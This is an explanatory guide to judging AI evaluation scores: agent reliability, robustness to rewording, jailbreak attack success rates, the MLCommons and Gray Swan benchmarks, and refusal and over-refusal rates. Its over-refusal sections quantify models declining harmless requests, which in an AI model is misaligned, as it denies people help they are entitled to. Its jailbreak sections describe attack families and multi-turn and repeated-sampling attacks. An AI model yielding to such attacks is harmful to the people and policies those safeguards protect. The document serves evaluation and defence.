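An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, so it has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, from τ-bench. The researchers left out another 24 airline tasks because an earlier review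 had found errors in them.

Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also gave the models five rewordings of each task, altered the tools' naming and data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They measured consistency across the five identical runs like this:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

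A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The insurer's model would score 0.94 on its 500 questions. That includes full credit for the 35 questions the model always got wrong, so a high consistency score means that results are repeatable, but not necessarily right.

All 15 models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Most models still performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but rewording the instructions lowered some models' performance much more than others', and the newest models were only modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a more serious problem than a rephrased request. They also note that they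 tested only some of the tool changes an agent would encounter in use.

The evidence is limited for customer service, the setting closest to the insurer's. With only 26 tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the score, and a different harness might have produced a different pattern. The insurer can still use the study's design by running each of its own claim filings five times and changing a field name in the claims form to see what breaks.

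### The tester chooses the alterations

A robustness score measures how stable a model's results are under the alterations in the test, and other alterations could give a very different score. Two studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on problems from GSM8K. Faghih and colleagues found conflicting results across rewordings on 22% of the problems, while the figures that Thakur, An and colleagues reported in *The Wording Effect* (2026) imply conflicts on 71%.

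Their methods explain much of the gap. Faghih and colleagues rephrased each question and used two automatic checks to discard any version whose meaning might have changed. Thakur and colleagues also retold problems from the viewpoint of an artist or a detective, turned statements into strings of questions, and rewrote problems as computer code. Few of the insurer's members would phrase a question in any of these ways.

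The number of rewordings matters as well, because each extra one can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it. Thakur and colleagues used about 20 per problem on average. Microsoft's Phi-4 model scored 93.4% on GSM8K as written, but it solved only 38.2% of the problems in every rewording. A small failure rate per rewording can produce a drop this large. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 4.4% chance of making the model fail a problem it had solved, it would solve only 41% of those problems in every rewording, the same share as Phi-4. Worst-case accuracy over five rewordings therefore can't be compared with worst-case accuracy over 20.

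An overall rate also depends on how many alterations of each type the tester included. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, shuffling rows or columns did relatively little damage. Adding rows explicitly marked as not real observations, which the models should have ignored, was the most harmful change for all eight models. Two of the 12 types of alteration, misleading extra columns and conversions between wide and long tables, make up 36% of the altered files. A company whose spreadsheets never change shape should apply its own weights to the rates for each type.

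The insurer can take its alterations from call-centre transcripts, which will contain many ways members ask whether a treatment is covered, along with the misspellings and missing details that a model asked to "rephrase this question" tends to leave out. If the insurer samples these wordings at random, the average accuracy across them estimates what members would experience, which a worst-case score over deliberately strange rewordings does not.

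### Checking that the right answer survives

A robustness test is fair only if the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged, and a small edit can easily change it. If a member hasn't yet met her deductible, the answer to "Does my plan cover physiotherapy?" is yes, but the answer to "Will you pay for my physiotherapy?" is no. A test that treats these questions as equivalent would make a model look unstable for answering both correctly.

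Automatic checks miss some invalid alterations. After automated validation, Shi and colleagues had ten experts review the altered files, and kept a file only if at least 90% of the votes judged it valid. About 14% of the candidates failed this review. If all of those had changed the right answer and stayed in the test, a perfectly stable model would have appeared to fail about 14% of the altered versions. The best model in the study, Claude Sonnet 5, had an average ASR of 9.1%, so errors on this scale could hide the differences between good models.

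Thakur and colleagues relied on a language model to reject faulty rewordings and did not compare its decisions with human ones. When different models did the generating, validating and marking, the average share of problems lost to rewording fell from 45.9% to 34.0%, though the order of the tested models hardly changed. In one of their examples, Phi-4 fails a reworded problem about the thickness of four books by replying that it lacks information. The shortened rewording in the paper contains only questions and none of the measurements, so a reader can't tell whether the reply was wrong.

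The alteration should also keep the difficulty roughly the same. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, the right answer stayed the same, but GPT-5's accuracy with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9% because the wrong options had become easy to rule out. In another test, they swapped the image so that a different option became correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% on 40 questions. That test is useful for checking whether the model uses the image, but it doesn't measure robustness in the sense used here, because an unchanged answer would be wrong.

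The insurer can have a claims handler answer each reworded question from the policy documents without seeing the original. If the handler's answer differs from the answer key, the insurer should drop the rewording.

### Small drops from low starting points

A model that solves little has little to lose. On MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Thakur and colleagues report these results for a weak model and a stronger one:

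| | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right as written | 9.0% | 58.8% |
| Right in every version | 0.0% | 15.2% |
| Points lost | 9.0 | 43.6 |
| Share of solved problems lost | 100% | 74% |

Mistral-7B failed at least one rewording of every problem it had solved, yet it looks far more robust when judged by points lost. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. This is true in points, but largely because a model that scores 9% can't lose more than nine points. On GSM8K, too, Mistral-7B lost a larger share of the problems it had solved (94%, against 59% for Phi-4).

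The same thing happens with Shi and colleagues' milder alterations. On one of their two datasets, Qwen3-30B-A3B had a RAD of 8.1 points and GPT-5.5 one of 9.2, so the Qwen model seems slightly more robust. But its ASR was 34.9%, about twice GPT-5.5's 17.0%.

Measures that count how often a model's answers change, regardless of whether they are right, can mislead in the same way. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) warns that a heavily compressed model may rarely change its answer because it is insensitive to changes in the input. In the extreme case, a model that always picks option A never changes its answer, and its accuracy on four-option questions would stay at about 25% after any rewording.

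A buyer should therefore read every drop beside the accuracy as written and the conditional failure rate. The conditional rate still isn't an entirely fair way to compare two models, because each model's rate covers only the questions it solved as written. A stronger model will have solved more of the hard questions, and it may be more likely to fail those when they are altered. If the insurer has per-question results, it can compare its candidates on the questions that all of them answered correctly as written.

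## Judging a jailbreak-resistance score

The rewordings in a robustness test imitate what ordinary users type, while a jailbreak tester searches for wordings that make the model fail. The attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and how hard the tester searched. A low rate may mean that the model is resistant or that the attacks were weak.

### The threat model behind a rate

In computer security, a threat model describes the attack that a defence is supposed to withstand. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaks with three parts. The goals are the harmful requests of interest and how likely each one is. The conditions are what the attacker may do, such as how many attempts they get, whether they can change the model's settings, and whether they can practise on the model itself or only on a different one. The success criteria specify which responses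 count as harmful. The attack success rate estimates how often attacks succeed under that threat model, so two rates can both be correct but not comparable if their threat models differ.

The insurer might worry about a member who wants help forging a medical invoice. He has to type each message into the chat window, and the insurer can close his account after a few suspicious ones. The attack success rate from a test with thousands of automated attempts would greatly overstate what he could achieve. That rate would be more relevant if the insurer let other companies' software send requests to the assistant.

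The goals also determine how much one assistant's resistance matters. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that protection varies widely across developers' models, and points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. Someone who wants general instructions for a weapon can use the weakest model available, so a more resistant model in the insurer's assistant would do little to stop them. But an attacker who wants the assistant to file a false claim has to break that particular assistant. The insurer should therefore pay most attention to goals like this, which it will probably have to write itself.

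### Three rates from the same attacks

Only some testers who report an attack success rate count the goals that at least one attack reached. Suppose a tester tries three attacks once each on 100 goals. Attack A reaches 40 goals, B reaches 30 and C reaches 20, with no overlap, so together they reach 90 goals.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 90 ÷ 300 | 30% |
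| Goals reached by the best single attack | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Goals reached by at least one attack | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |

The 40% rate is relevant to an attacker who reuses one prompt copied from a forum, and the 90% rate to one who tries everything. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers label both rates "Top-1", and that many studies define their rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

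An attack success rate can depend heavily on how many responses are collected for each request and how they are counted. Huang and colleagues reported a rate of 89% for their own method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established one. For their own method, they collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 model settings. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the grader marked that one. For the established method, they collected a single response to each request.

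At least one of 392 responses will often be harmful even if almost all of them are safe. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the pass@k formula gives a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) that at least one is. The established method had generated up to 500 versions of each attack, so Huang and colleagues could have given it 392 attempts too. Without such a test, the two figures don't show which method is more effective.

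Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether some settings made the model more vulnerable, as the original study had claimed. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. When they counted one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate was much higher for settings that make responses more varied.

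In an invented example, a single response succeeds 20% of the time on average under each of two settings. Under the first, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. Under the second, 20 requests succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. Over 49 independent responses to each request, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once is 20% under the first setting and about 94% under the second.

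Repetition alone can make an attack look powerful. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 attempts per goal, against plain requests that got only one attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak method had reached 88% on this model, and many others had reached less than 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point difference isn't reliable. Before crediting a jailbreak with a high success rate, a tester should show that it beats the plain request with the same number of attempts.

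### Requests that are not harmful

A rate can also be high because the model complied with requests it had no reason to refuse. Chu and colleagues used 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from large providers' usage policies. The models complied with 31% to 52% of the plain requests at the first attempt, and with 80% to 94% in some categories.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. The original study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as evidence that jailbreaks could get around OpenAI's ban. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine requests would have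 had a 90% jailbreak success rate.

These are the critics' judgements, but the requests are public, so a buyer can check them. The insurer could ask a compliance officer to read every request in a test and decide whether answering it would break the insurer's rules. Some labels would change from harmless to prohibited, because investment advice is generally harmless but off limits for this assistant.

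The same problem affects comparisons between categories. If a model complies with 40% of fraud requests and 20% of hate requests, the fraud requests may have been milder or more cleverly written. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison when both sets are samples of real traffic, because the rates then show how often each kind of failure occurs in use.

### How the MLCommons benchmark works

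The industry consortium MLCommons has built a benchmark that addresses several of these problems. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent every harmful request to each model twice over, once in plain words and again in versions rewritten by known jailbreak methods. The plain requests show how the model behaves without an attack. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

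Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses to attacked requests

The goals were 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. The researchers started with about 12,000 public prompts and ran them on 12 models. They kept prompts that had drawn at least two responses marked unsafe, ranked these by how many models had responded safely, and hand-picked 24 of the top 75 for each hazard. The results therefore apply to requests that most models refuse but some don't, and don't estimate how a model would treat the harmful requests that a product receives.

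The attacker could send only one text message and had no access to the model's weights or system prompt. The benchmark used 12 attacks from published research, practitioners and community submissions, each in the configuration that had worked best on three trial models. The researchers left one attack out of the results because the grader couldn't assess it properly.

An ensemble of language models gave each response two marks from 0 to 2, one for how far it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much usable help it gave. A response counted as unsafe if it got a 2 on either mark, except for privacy and sexual content, where only the mark for help counted. A response that excuses a crime without explaining how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe, as working instructions do. A buyer who cares only about practical help would need the mark for help by itself.

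The tested models were eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by number of downloads. Three had up to 31 billion parameters and five were larger.

### What the MLCommons benchmark found

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for attacked ones, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 points.

| Hazard | Gap in points | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
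| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
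| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The models refused plain requests about violent crime and weapons most reliably, but those hazards also had the largest gaps between plain and attack results. A low failure rate on plain requests is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack. The plain rates also come from small samples. Each is based on 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three responses.

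MLCommons calls the 18.65% an attack success rate, but it is the share of responses that were unsafe, not the share of requests on which at least one attack worked. If the researchers had applied all 11 attacks to every request, each request would have drawn about two unsafe responses per model on average. An attacker who tried all 11 could then have succeeded on anywhere from 18.65% of requests, if the unsafe responses were concentrated on as few requests as possible, to 100%, if every request drew at least one.

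The average also combines attacks with very different success rates. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrapper and schema attacks 32.8%. Four other families ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. An attacker would prefer the more effective families, and a benchmark with more of those attacks would have reported a larger gap for the same models.

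The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models. It must have averaged close to zero for the five larger ones, since the average over all eight was 7.57. With only eight models, this is weak evidence that size protects a model. One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used to generate and select the attacks, which may have inflated its gap.

### Models that appear safer under attack

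Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to attacked requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but say their results can't distinguish between them.

A model may recognise the form of an attack and refuse whatever it contains. It may also fail to understand a disguised request and give a harmless but useless reply, in which case a more capable successor could be more vulnerable. Or it may give harmful help in a disguised form that the grader fails to decode. The choice of requests could also contribute, because the researchers used the benchmark's own grader to find plain requests that drew unsafe responses. Some requests may have been selected because the grader tends to wrongly mark responses to them as unsafe.

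The insurer could investigate by putting harmless questions into the same disguises. A model that refuses them is reacting to the form, and might also refuse a member who pastes in an oddly formatted letter. A nonsensical reply suggests the model didn't understand the question. If the model answers correctly, it can probably read the disguise, so its refusals of harmful requests are better evidence of resistance.

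### Errors and exclusions in the MLCommons results

The researchers checked the grader against 859 responses that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate cannot hold for the benchmark's own responses, because the grader would then have flagged at least 37.9% of them even if all were safe, and the reported unsafe rate was only 18.65%. Correcting that rate with these error rates would give a negative number. The labelled responses came from only 15 requests and were probably harder to grade.

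The labels are also uncertain. Nine reviewers labeled 40 of the responses and agreed well on which were unsafe (0.88 on the study's reliability measure), but one person labeled the rest.

A more serious problem for the Resilience Gap is that the grader may make more mistakes on attacked responses, which often have unusual formats. If its false positive rate were about eight points higher on them, the whole 7.57-point gap could appear without any change in the models' behaviour. Missed harmful responses could also make the measured gap smaller than the real one. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, though they consider the grader stable enough for ranking models against a reference model. Such a ranking removes only the errors that affect all models equally.

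The benchmark excludes multi-turn conversations, images, tools and agents, but the insurer's assistant holds conversations, uses tools and will read uploaded letters that could contain hostile instructions. The benchmark also leaves out specialised advice (medical, legal and financial questions), because its safety standard allows a full answer if the model adds a disclaimer. MLCommons withholds each model's results by hazard until it can give them a margin of error, so the insurer can't look up which of the eight models best resists requests about non-violent crime.

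### Scores for current commercial models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer, closed models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs private sets of attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. These are its results for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

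Each figure is the average chance that a single attack, of one or several turns, succeeds. If every attack on Gemini 4 Neon had the same independent 5.7% chance, at least one of 50 attacks would succeed 95% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, at 1.4% per attack, at least one would succeed 51% of the time. The true chances over 50 attacks are probably lower, because some goals are harder to achieve than others.

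Gray Swan describes these benchmarks as tests of how well safeguards hold, and those safeguards could include the provider's filters as well as the model's own training. Before relying on the 1.4%, the insurer should find out whether the filters were on during the tests and whether its own contract would provide the same ones.

Gray Swan also runs public contests. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attempt here is a single message from a participant, so these rates are not comparable with those in the table, where an attempt may take several turns. Across the contest, participants achieved 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%, according to the published counts. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% therefore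 combines many people who never succeeded with a minority who succeeded repeatedly, which makes it a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do.

OpenAI's own accounts need the same scrutiny. *Path to Astra* says the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse in cybersecurity. The delay doesn't show how often attacks succeed. The insurer would need the attack success rate, along with the number of attempts per request and the state of the filters. A refusal rate would not be enough, since a model can fail to refuse and still give no useful help. The system card for GPT-5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, says its results come from an offline setting unless it notes otherwise (OpenAI, 2026), so they may not reflect every filter in the live product.

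OpenAI's system card of November 2026 describes a decline in GPT-6.2's jailbreak resistance. According to the card, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A buyer should check whether any published rate for these models was measured before or after that adjustment.

### Attackers who adapt

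Testing a model against a fixed set of known attacks does not establish an upper limit on how often an attacker who adapts could succeed. If one wording fails, the attacker can use the model's reply to choose the next, or try an attack invented after the test.

Results from Cisco, which sells AI security products, show how much can change when an attack may continue over several turns:

| Model | One turn | Several turns |
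|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |

With one turn the two models are almost equal, but with several turns GPT-5.4's rate is more than twice as high. Eight of the 15 models Cisco tested had a gap of more than 15 points between their single-turn and multi-turn rates. However, three versions of Amazon's Nova did better against longer attacks. The rate can also differ between settings of the same model. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was almost 45 points lower with reasoning turned on. A buyer therefore can't estimate multi-turn resistance by multiplying a single-turn rate by a typical factor.

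The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how much expert time it takes to find a jailbreak. This measure accounts for adaptation, because the experts change their approach as they learn. It can also distinguish between models with the same attack success rate. If experts eventually break two models, both have a rate of 100%, but one may have taken an hour and the other a week. A buyer can compare that time with what an attacker would gain. Forty hours of skilled work is a strong deterrent to someone who wants to forge one small invoice, but not to a group that could reuse the method on thousands of claims.

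Measuring how long experts take to find a break needs careful statistics because some will not find one within the time allowed. Suppose the insurer gives five testers up to 40 hours each. Three find a break, after 6, 14 and 30 hours, and two find none. The average of the three successful times is 16.7 hours, which is too low because it leaves out the two testers who worked 40 hours without finding a break. The median for all five is 30 hours. If the chance of finding a break stays constant over time, the results can also be summarized as three breaks in 130 hours of work, or about one per 43 hours.

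The result depends on the testers' skill, their tools and what they already know about the model. It also measures only the effort needed to find a break. Once someone publishes a break, others may be able to copy it in minutes, at least until the provider responds. A report of how long experts took to break a model should therefore state whether the break worked for one request or many.

Counts of attempts can't replace this measure, because a person might need a full day for 100 attempts that a program could make in a minute. In a month-long contest with UK AISI, for example, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successful breaks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, or about 3.4%, but that rate doesn't show how long the attempts took.

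### What a fixed set of attacks can still show

A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing models. If two models face the same attacks under the same conditions, a difference in their rates can't come from one tester being more skilful. Participants in a contest learn as they go, so a higher break rate in a later month may reflect better attackers.

The same property lets testers detect when a new version is worse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 describes such a test, which inserts known jailbreaks into examples of disallowed requests. According to Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on this test, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. If the score is the share of safe responses, the failure rate rose about fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.2%. A buyer who assumed the newer model was at least as resistant would have been wrong, and known attacks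 were enough to show this.

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once developers can train on it. MLCommons therefore keeps its attacked prompts secret, and Gray Swan does the same with its benchmark items, though this makes outside checks harder. The insurer could keep a private set of attacks aimed at goals it chooses and rerun it whenever the provider changes the model. It should also occasionally give a skilled tester a few days with the assistant and add whatever the tester finds to the set.

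### A checklist for comparing two rates

Before the insurer compares the attack success rates of two models, it should check the following points.

1. **Goals:** Both tests use the same requests, and someone has confirmed that answering each one would break the relevant policy.
2. **Attacker:** Both tests allow the same number of turns and the same access to the model's settings and weights.
3. **Attempts:** Both give each goal the same number of attempts and count successes in the same way. If they don't, the insurer needs the result of every attempt in order to recount them.
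4. **Attacks:** Both use the same attacks or the same search effort, and the tester didn't develop the attacks on only one of the models.
5. **Plain requests:** The tester also reports how often each model complies without an attack, over the same number of attempts.
6. **Grader:** Both use the same definition of success, and the tester has measured the grader's errors separately for each model.
7. **Configuration:** The model versions and settings match what the insurer would buy, and the provider's filters are either on in both tests or off in both.
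8. **Margin of error:** The difference is larger than chance would explain, with the sample size counted in goals and not in attempts.

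## Judging refusal and over-refusal rates

Testers often measure refusal rates by sending harmful requests without any attack. But nearly all the requests the insurer receives are harmless, so it also needs the over-refusal rate.

### Two errors and one boundary

A model can answer a request that it should decline, or decline one that it should answer. A developer can make either error rarer without improving the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a model has a rough sense of how dangerous each request is and declines everything beyond some boundary. These invented figures show the same model with the boundary in five places:

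| Boundary | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 100% | 100% |
| Strict | 98% | 12% |
| Moderate | 90% | 3% |
| Lenient | 70% | 0.5% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% |

Reading the two rates together can show whether one model is better than another. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones beats the moderate setting on both rates, so it must be better at telling the two kinds of request apart. If it refused 8% of the harmless requests instead, it might just have a stricter boundary.

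Some benchmarks measure both errors on matched requests. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, pairs every adversarial prompt in its FORTRESS benchmark with a harmless one and publishes both a risk score for harmful content and an over-refusal score.

### Why most refusals concern harmless requests

Suppose 0.1% of the assistant's one million daily requests are harmful, and the model has a refusal rate of 98% and an over-refusal rate of 2%.

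| | Declined | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 20,960 | 979,040 | 1,000,000 |

Only 980 of the 20,960 refusals (4.7%) concern harmful requests. The over-refusal rate is low, but it applies to 999 times as many requests as the refusal rate does. If h is the harmful share of traffic, r the refusal rate and o the over-refusal rate, then:

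harmful share of refusals = h × r ÷ (h × r + (1 − h) × o)

The over-refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the refusals to concern harmful requests. Until then, a refusal is poor evidence that a member has made a harmful request. If the insurer closed accounts after a single refusal, it would penalise about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one.

By the same arithmetic, if a stricter boundary raised the refusal rate to 99% and the over-refusal rate to 3%, the assistant would decline ten more harmful requests a day and 9,990 more harmless ones. If every member it wrongly turned away then phoned the insurer, at a cost of $5 a call, each extra harmful request declined would cost the insurer about $5,000. That might be worth paying to withhold instructions that could kill someone, but not to withhold advice on padding a small claim.

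### Three kinds of test prompt

The insurer can't simply put published rates into this formula, because testers choose their prompts for other purposes than to resemble its traffic.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page describes a set of 400 plainly harmful prompts on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical harm. It gives results for 81 models, graded by a classifier. This version sends each prompt directly, while the original benchmark wraps the prompts in 16 attack methods. A "HarmBench score" may therefore be a refusal rate on direct requests or a measure of jailbreak resistance.

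Other prompts are harmless but look harmful. "Will you cover a shot in the knee?" is a question about an injection, but a cautious model might react to the word "shot". Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 items that pairs prompts like this with unsafe ones that look similar. The lab lists both HarmBench and XSTest as saturated, so neither is likely to distinguish between the insurer's candidates. The full OR-Bench collection has about 80,000 prompts. The subset in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* has 150 harmless but sensitive prompts and 150 toxic prompts per model. With 150 prompts, an over-refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

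An over-refusal rate measured on lookalikes can greatly overstate the rate in use. Suppose 1% of the insurer's harmless requests sound dangerous, and the model declines 20% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. The rate on a lookalike test would be 20%, but the model would decline only about 0.3% of all harmless requests from members. The 20% is still useful because it shows how the model treats members with sensitive questions.

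Testers also select harmful prompts for their difficulty. The guidelines in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reserve the top rating for prompts that are difficult and reveal differences between models, and require rewriting any that are too easy. The resulting set leaves out easy cases, as do the accuracy benchmarks that keep only hard questions. Tests can also come from past mistakes. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that when it finds a new way for a model to fail, it often creates a fixed test for that failure.

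### Scores on OpenAI's challenging conversations

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports results on "Production Benchmarks", a set of conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. The OpenAI update of August 2026 gives these scores, among others, where higher is better:

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
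| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.901 | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

If each score is the share of responses without disallowed content, the failure rate in the non-violent category, which probably covers insurance fraud, fell from 6.6% to 0.3%. Neither figure measures how often the model would fail on real traffic. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, of which 20 are as hard as the ones in such a test set. A model that fails on 10% of the hard requests and 0.1% of the others would give about three harmful answers a day, a failure rate of 0.3%, compared with 10% on a test made up only of hard requests.

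Selecting prompts that a model has failed can also create the appearance of progress. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of responding unsafely to each of 1,000 borderline prompts, and the tester keeps the 100 or so that it fails. If the tester runs the same model on those prompts again, it will fail only about ten, so its failure rate will drop from 100% to 10% even though the model hasn't changed. To compare an old model with a new one, the tester should therefore do new runs of both on the same prompts, preferably prompts chosen without using either model's results.

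OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. In a separate section of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI forecasts changes in disallowed content by simulating deployment, rather than using the score on hard prompts as its forecast.

### Safe completions

According to OpenAI, all GPT-5 models use "safe-completions", a safety-training approach that aims to prevent disallowed content. It trains a model to give as much help as the policy allows, rather than only choose between a full answer and a refusal. For example, a member who asks what the insurer checks on a medical invoice may be worried about a clerical error or planning a forgery. The assistant could explain how to correct an invoice without explaining how to get a false one accepted.

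A grader that looks for refusals would count this response as a failure if the request were on its harmful list. The next table shows how much this can matter, using invented results for 100 harmful requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 60 | 85 |
| Safe partial answers | 30 | 0 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 15 |
| Refusal rate | 60% | 85% |
| Responses without harmful content | 90% | 85% |

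Model B has the higher refusal rate but gives harmful help more often. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations uses a measure like the one in the last row. Its main metric, "not_unsafe", checks that the output contains nothing the relevant policy disallows. It doesn't count needless refusals, so the insurer would need to measure over-refusal separately.

Safe completions make over-refusal harder to count too. If a member asks for the usual maximum dose of a common painkiller and the model only tells her to see a doctor, it hasn't answered her question, but a keyword rule would count it as answered.

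More detailed marking avoids some of these problems. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusal in African languages, distinguishes between appropriate refusal or redirection, harmful assistance, and unjustified refusal. A response that meaningfully facilitates harm counts as harmful assistance even if it contains a disclaimer or partial refusal. The insurer could also mark whether a harmless question received a useful answer.

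### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future*, which Artificial Analysis published on 1 December 2026, introduces an index that combines both errors in one score. Four of its five parts are versions of public evaluations: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is Artificial Analysis' own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

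The index averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the share of harmless requests that the model answers, with more weight on refusals because of the harms involved. The weight can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model C declines 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model D declines 93% and answers 98%. In a simple weighted average, D leads 94.7 to 92.7 if refusals get two-thirds of the weight, but C leads 95.2 to 94.0 if they get four-fifths.

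If these rates held in the insurer's traffic, C would give 60 fewer harmful answers a day than D but decline 179,820 more harmless requests. C would be the better choice only if one harmful answer did more damage than about 3,000 needless refusals. The insurer should therefore look up the two rates behind an index and weight them by its own estimate of the damage each kind of error does.

The index also covers only some of the harms the insurer cares about. Artificial Analysis chose to start with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as help with chemical weapons. It left out areas that depend on judgement or context, including bias, manipulation and data privacy. An assistant that looks up members' policies raises privacy questions every day, so the insurer will have to run its own privacy tests.

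Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This setup shows what a motivated attacker could get from each, but the comparison may be between a proprietary model plus its provider's filters and an open-weight model alone. An insurer that adds its own filter to an open-weight model could expect a higher refusal rate than the index reports.

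Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's interface. Suppose the interface blocks 15 of 100 harmful requests, and the model declines 80 and answers five. The published refusal rate is then 95%. If the insurer runs the same model without the provider's filter, the rate could be from 80% to 95%, depending on how many of the 15 blocked requests the model would have declined. The over-refusal rate needs the same breakdown, because a customer can rewrite its system prompt but may be unable to change a provider's filter.

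### Refusals that change with the wording

Two models with the same over-refusal rate can affect members differently. Suppose a tester writes 100 harmless questions in six wordings each, and both models refuse 30 of the 600 versions (5%). Model A refuses five questions in every wording, while Model B refuses 30 questions in one wording each. Rephrasing won't help a member who asks one of A's five questions, but the insurer can identify those questions and route them to staff. With B, rephrasing usually works, but the insurer will find it harder to predict who gets refused.

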